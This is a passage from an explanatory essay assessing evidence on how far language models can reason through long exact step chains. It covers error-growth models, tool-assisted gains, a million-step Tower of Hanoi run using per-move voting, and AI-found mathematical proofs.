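| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 25% | 85% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 94% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 93% | 29 |

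Guo and colleagues explain the decline with an error rate that grows along the chain. With the values they fitted for GPT-4o, the chance of a chain of *d* steps without errors is at most about

$$e^{-0.02d\,-\,0.0005d^2}$$

The first term is an error rate of 2 per cent per step, and the second is an increase of 0.1 percentage points with every further step. The formula gives 78 per cent at depth 10 and one half at depth 22. It fits well, but the values were chosen to match the same data, so the fit does not test the explanation. The formula also sets no fixed limit on the horizon. If training made both values ten times smaller, the horizon would move from 22 to about 99 steps.

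Their calculation of how much information attention can carry does not give a ceiling either. By this calculation, one layer of a GPT-3-sized model can carry about 18,000 bits, and specifying the order of 16 items takes only 44. Guo and colleagues accept that total capacity is not the constraint and suggest that attention becomes more diffuse as the chain grows. They measured this change and found lower accuracy where attention was more diffuse. But diffuseness and accuracy both change with depth, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other. They estimate that the change in attention would account for only about 11 per cent of the growth in errors.

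Their training experiment is also weak evidence about what an architecture can learn. They trained one eight-billion-parameter model on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length, and its accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. They had expected a rise of at least 5 points if the architecture were not the cause of the failures, but they chose that threshold themselves. The training set may also have been too small. The small transformers that Kraus and colleagues trained to track permutations may have needed more than seven million examples.

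The horizon also varies with the model and the task. It was 20 for the smaller Llama model and 28 for the larger one, while o3-mini, with a horizon of 31, beat the larger o3. Guo and colleagues ran the reasoning models at medium effort and describe their horizons as lower bounds. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, estimates a horizon of about 27 steps for a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters on addition, proof checking and grid navigation. GPT-5's 2,100 steps in the running-total task far exceed the estimates in both papers. This result rules out a general ceiling of about 30 steps for tasks with exact answers. It does not show that GPT-5 could make 2,100 swaps, because a running total is easier to keep track of than the order of 16 items.

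The proved limits do not rule out solving problems of this length. Merging rearrangements in pairs takes five rounds for 31 swaps. With 16 items, each merge has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 links to check, which fit easily into one GPT-3 layer. A model that writes out the whole order after each swap needs to write only 31 × 16 = 496 items.

### What tools add

The gains from tools in these tests are large, but they depend on what the tool does.

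| Test | Without the tool | With the tool | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, swaps at depths above 20 | 17–42% | 76–94% | Solves the whole puzzle |
| Guo and colleagues, three practical tasks with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 | 21–36% | 84–93% | Exact solver |
| He and colleagues, seven data structures | 0.38–0.73 | 0.44–0.95 | Runs code that the model wrote |

Guo and colleagues' solver finds the answer, so the model only has to pass on the problem and copy the result. The remaining failures came from formatting and copying errors, and the figures are therefore an upper limit on what a tool can add. In the test by He and colleagues, the model has to write a correct program for an interpreter to run, and the gain ranged from 0.02 to 0.55 across six models. The interpreter helped most with standard structures for which code is widely available, and less with unusual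 rules or problems told as stories. Writing code without running it brought no improvement, since the model still had to carry out every step.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write a long chain of thought. An ordinary program called the model separately for every move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position.

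A separate call for each move stops the text from growing, but it does not remove errors. At one error in 1,000 moves, a single run would contain about 1,000 mistakes. The program therefore collected several answers for every move and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of any other. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because preliminary tests had linked both to mistakes. If each answer is right with probability *p* and one wrong answer competes with it, a required lead of *k* votes picks the wrong one with probability

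$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}}$$

With *p* = 0.999 and a lead of *k* = 3 votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1 per cent. With *p* = 0.99, the chance of a perfect run would be only 34 per cent with the same lead, but 99 per cent with a lead of four. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting works only if the answers do not repeat the same mistake. Most did not, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

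The error rate per move stayed almost the same as the researchers added disks, unlike when models wrote one long answer. This suggests that the growing text causes much of the trouble. But the experiment does not show that a model can carry out a million steps alone. The researchers divided up the task and supplied the strategy, and an ordinary program stored the position and counted the votes. Each call was a small problem of fixed size, so the theorems about growing inputs do not apply to it.

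*LEAD* (2026) compares such isolated calls with other ways of carrying out long tasks. Its tests on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping give the model the optimal strategy and require both the move and the resulting position, so that errors in choosing a move can be distinguished from errors in updating the position. In many practical tasks, nobody knows beforehand how to divide the work into steps, and a single vote cannot establish whether a step was a good one.

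### Research mathematics as evidence

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, including proving the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP and finding that the number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n* to the power 9/4. Aaronson noted that the companies had repeatedly supported their results with Lean certificates. It would be odd to conclude that such systems face fundamental barriers to reasoning because a model failed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks.

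A wrong move in a puzzle test usually ends the attempt, but a system searching for a mathematical proof can discard its mistakes. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right only half the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If a checker tests each step before the model goes on, the model needs about 2,000 attempts at individual steps on average. A real search is less orderly, because a valid step can still lead nowhere, but the system can try many routes and needs only one that works.

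The results therefore show what a model can achieve with search and checking, but they are poor evidence of how reliably it works through a long calculation alone. They also don't give a failure rate, because a list of solved problems leaves out the ones the systems failed to solve. Marcus's 2023 argument was about models on their own, and he allowed that a hybrid might work.

These proofs do not contradict any theorem about transformers. The upper bounds concern inputs of every length, and the Riemann hypothesis is a single input. A large enough network with the right weights could print any proof of it from memory, so limits on expressivity do not stop a network from outputting a proof of any one theorem. The conditional limit on chains of thought of polynomial length also still holds, because it only rules out a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem. Deciding whether a statement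 has a formal proof of at most a given length is such a problem, but a system can find many important proofs without being able to decide every case.

AI-written proofs could make some of the conditional limits unconditional. Aaronson wrote in November 2026 that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof would make the limits on satisfiability unconditional, both for a single pass and for chains of thought of polynomial length.
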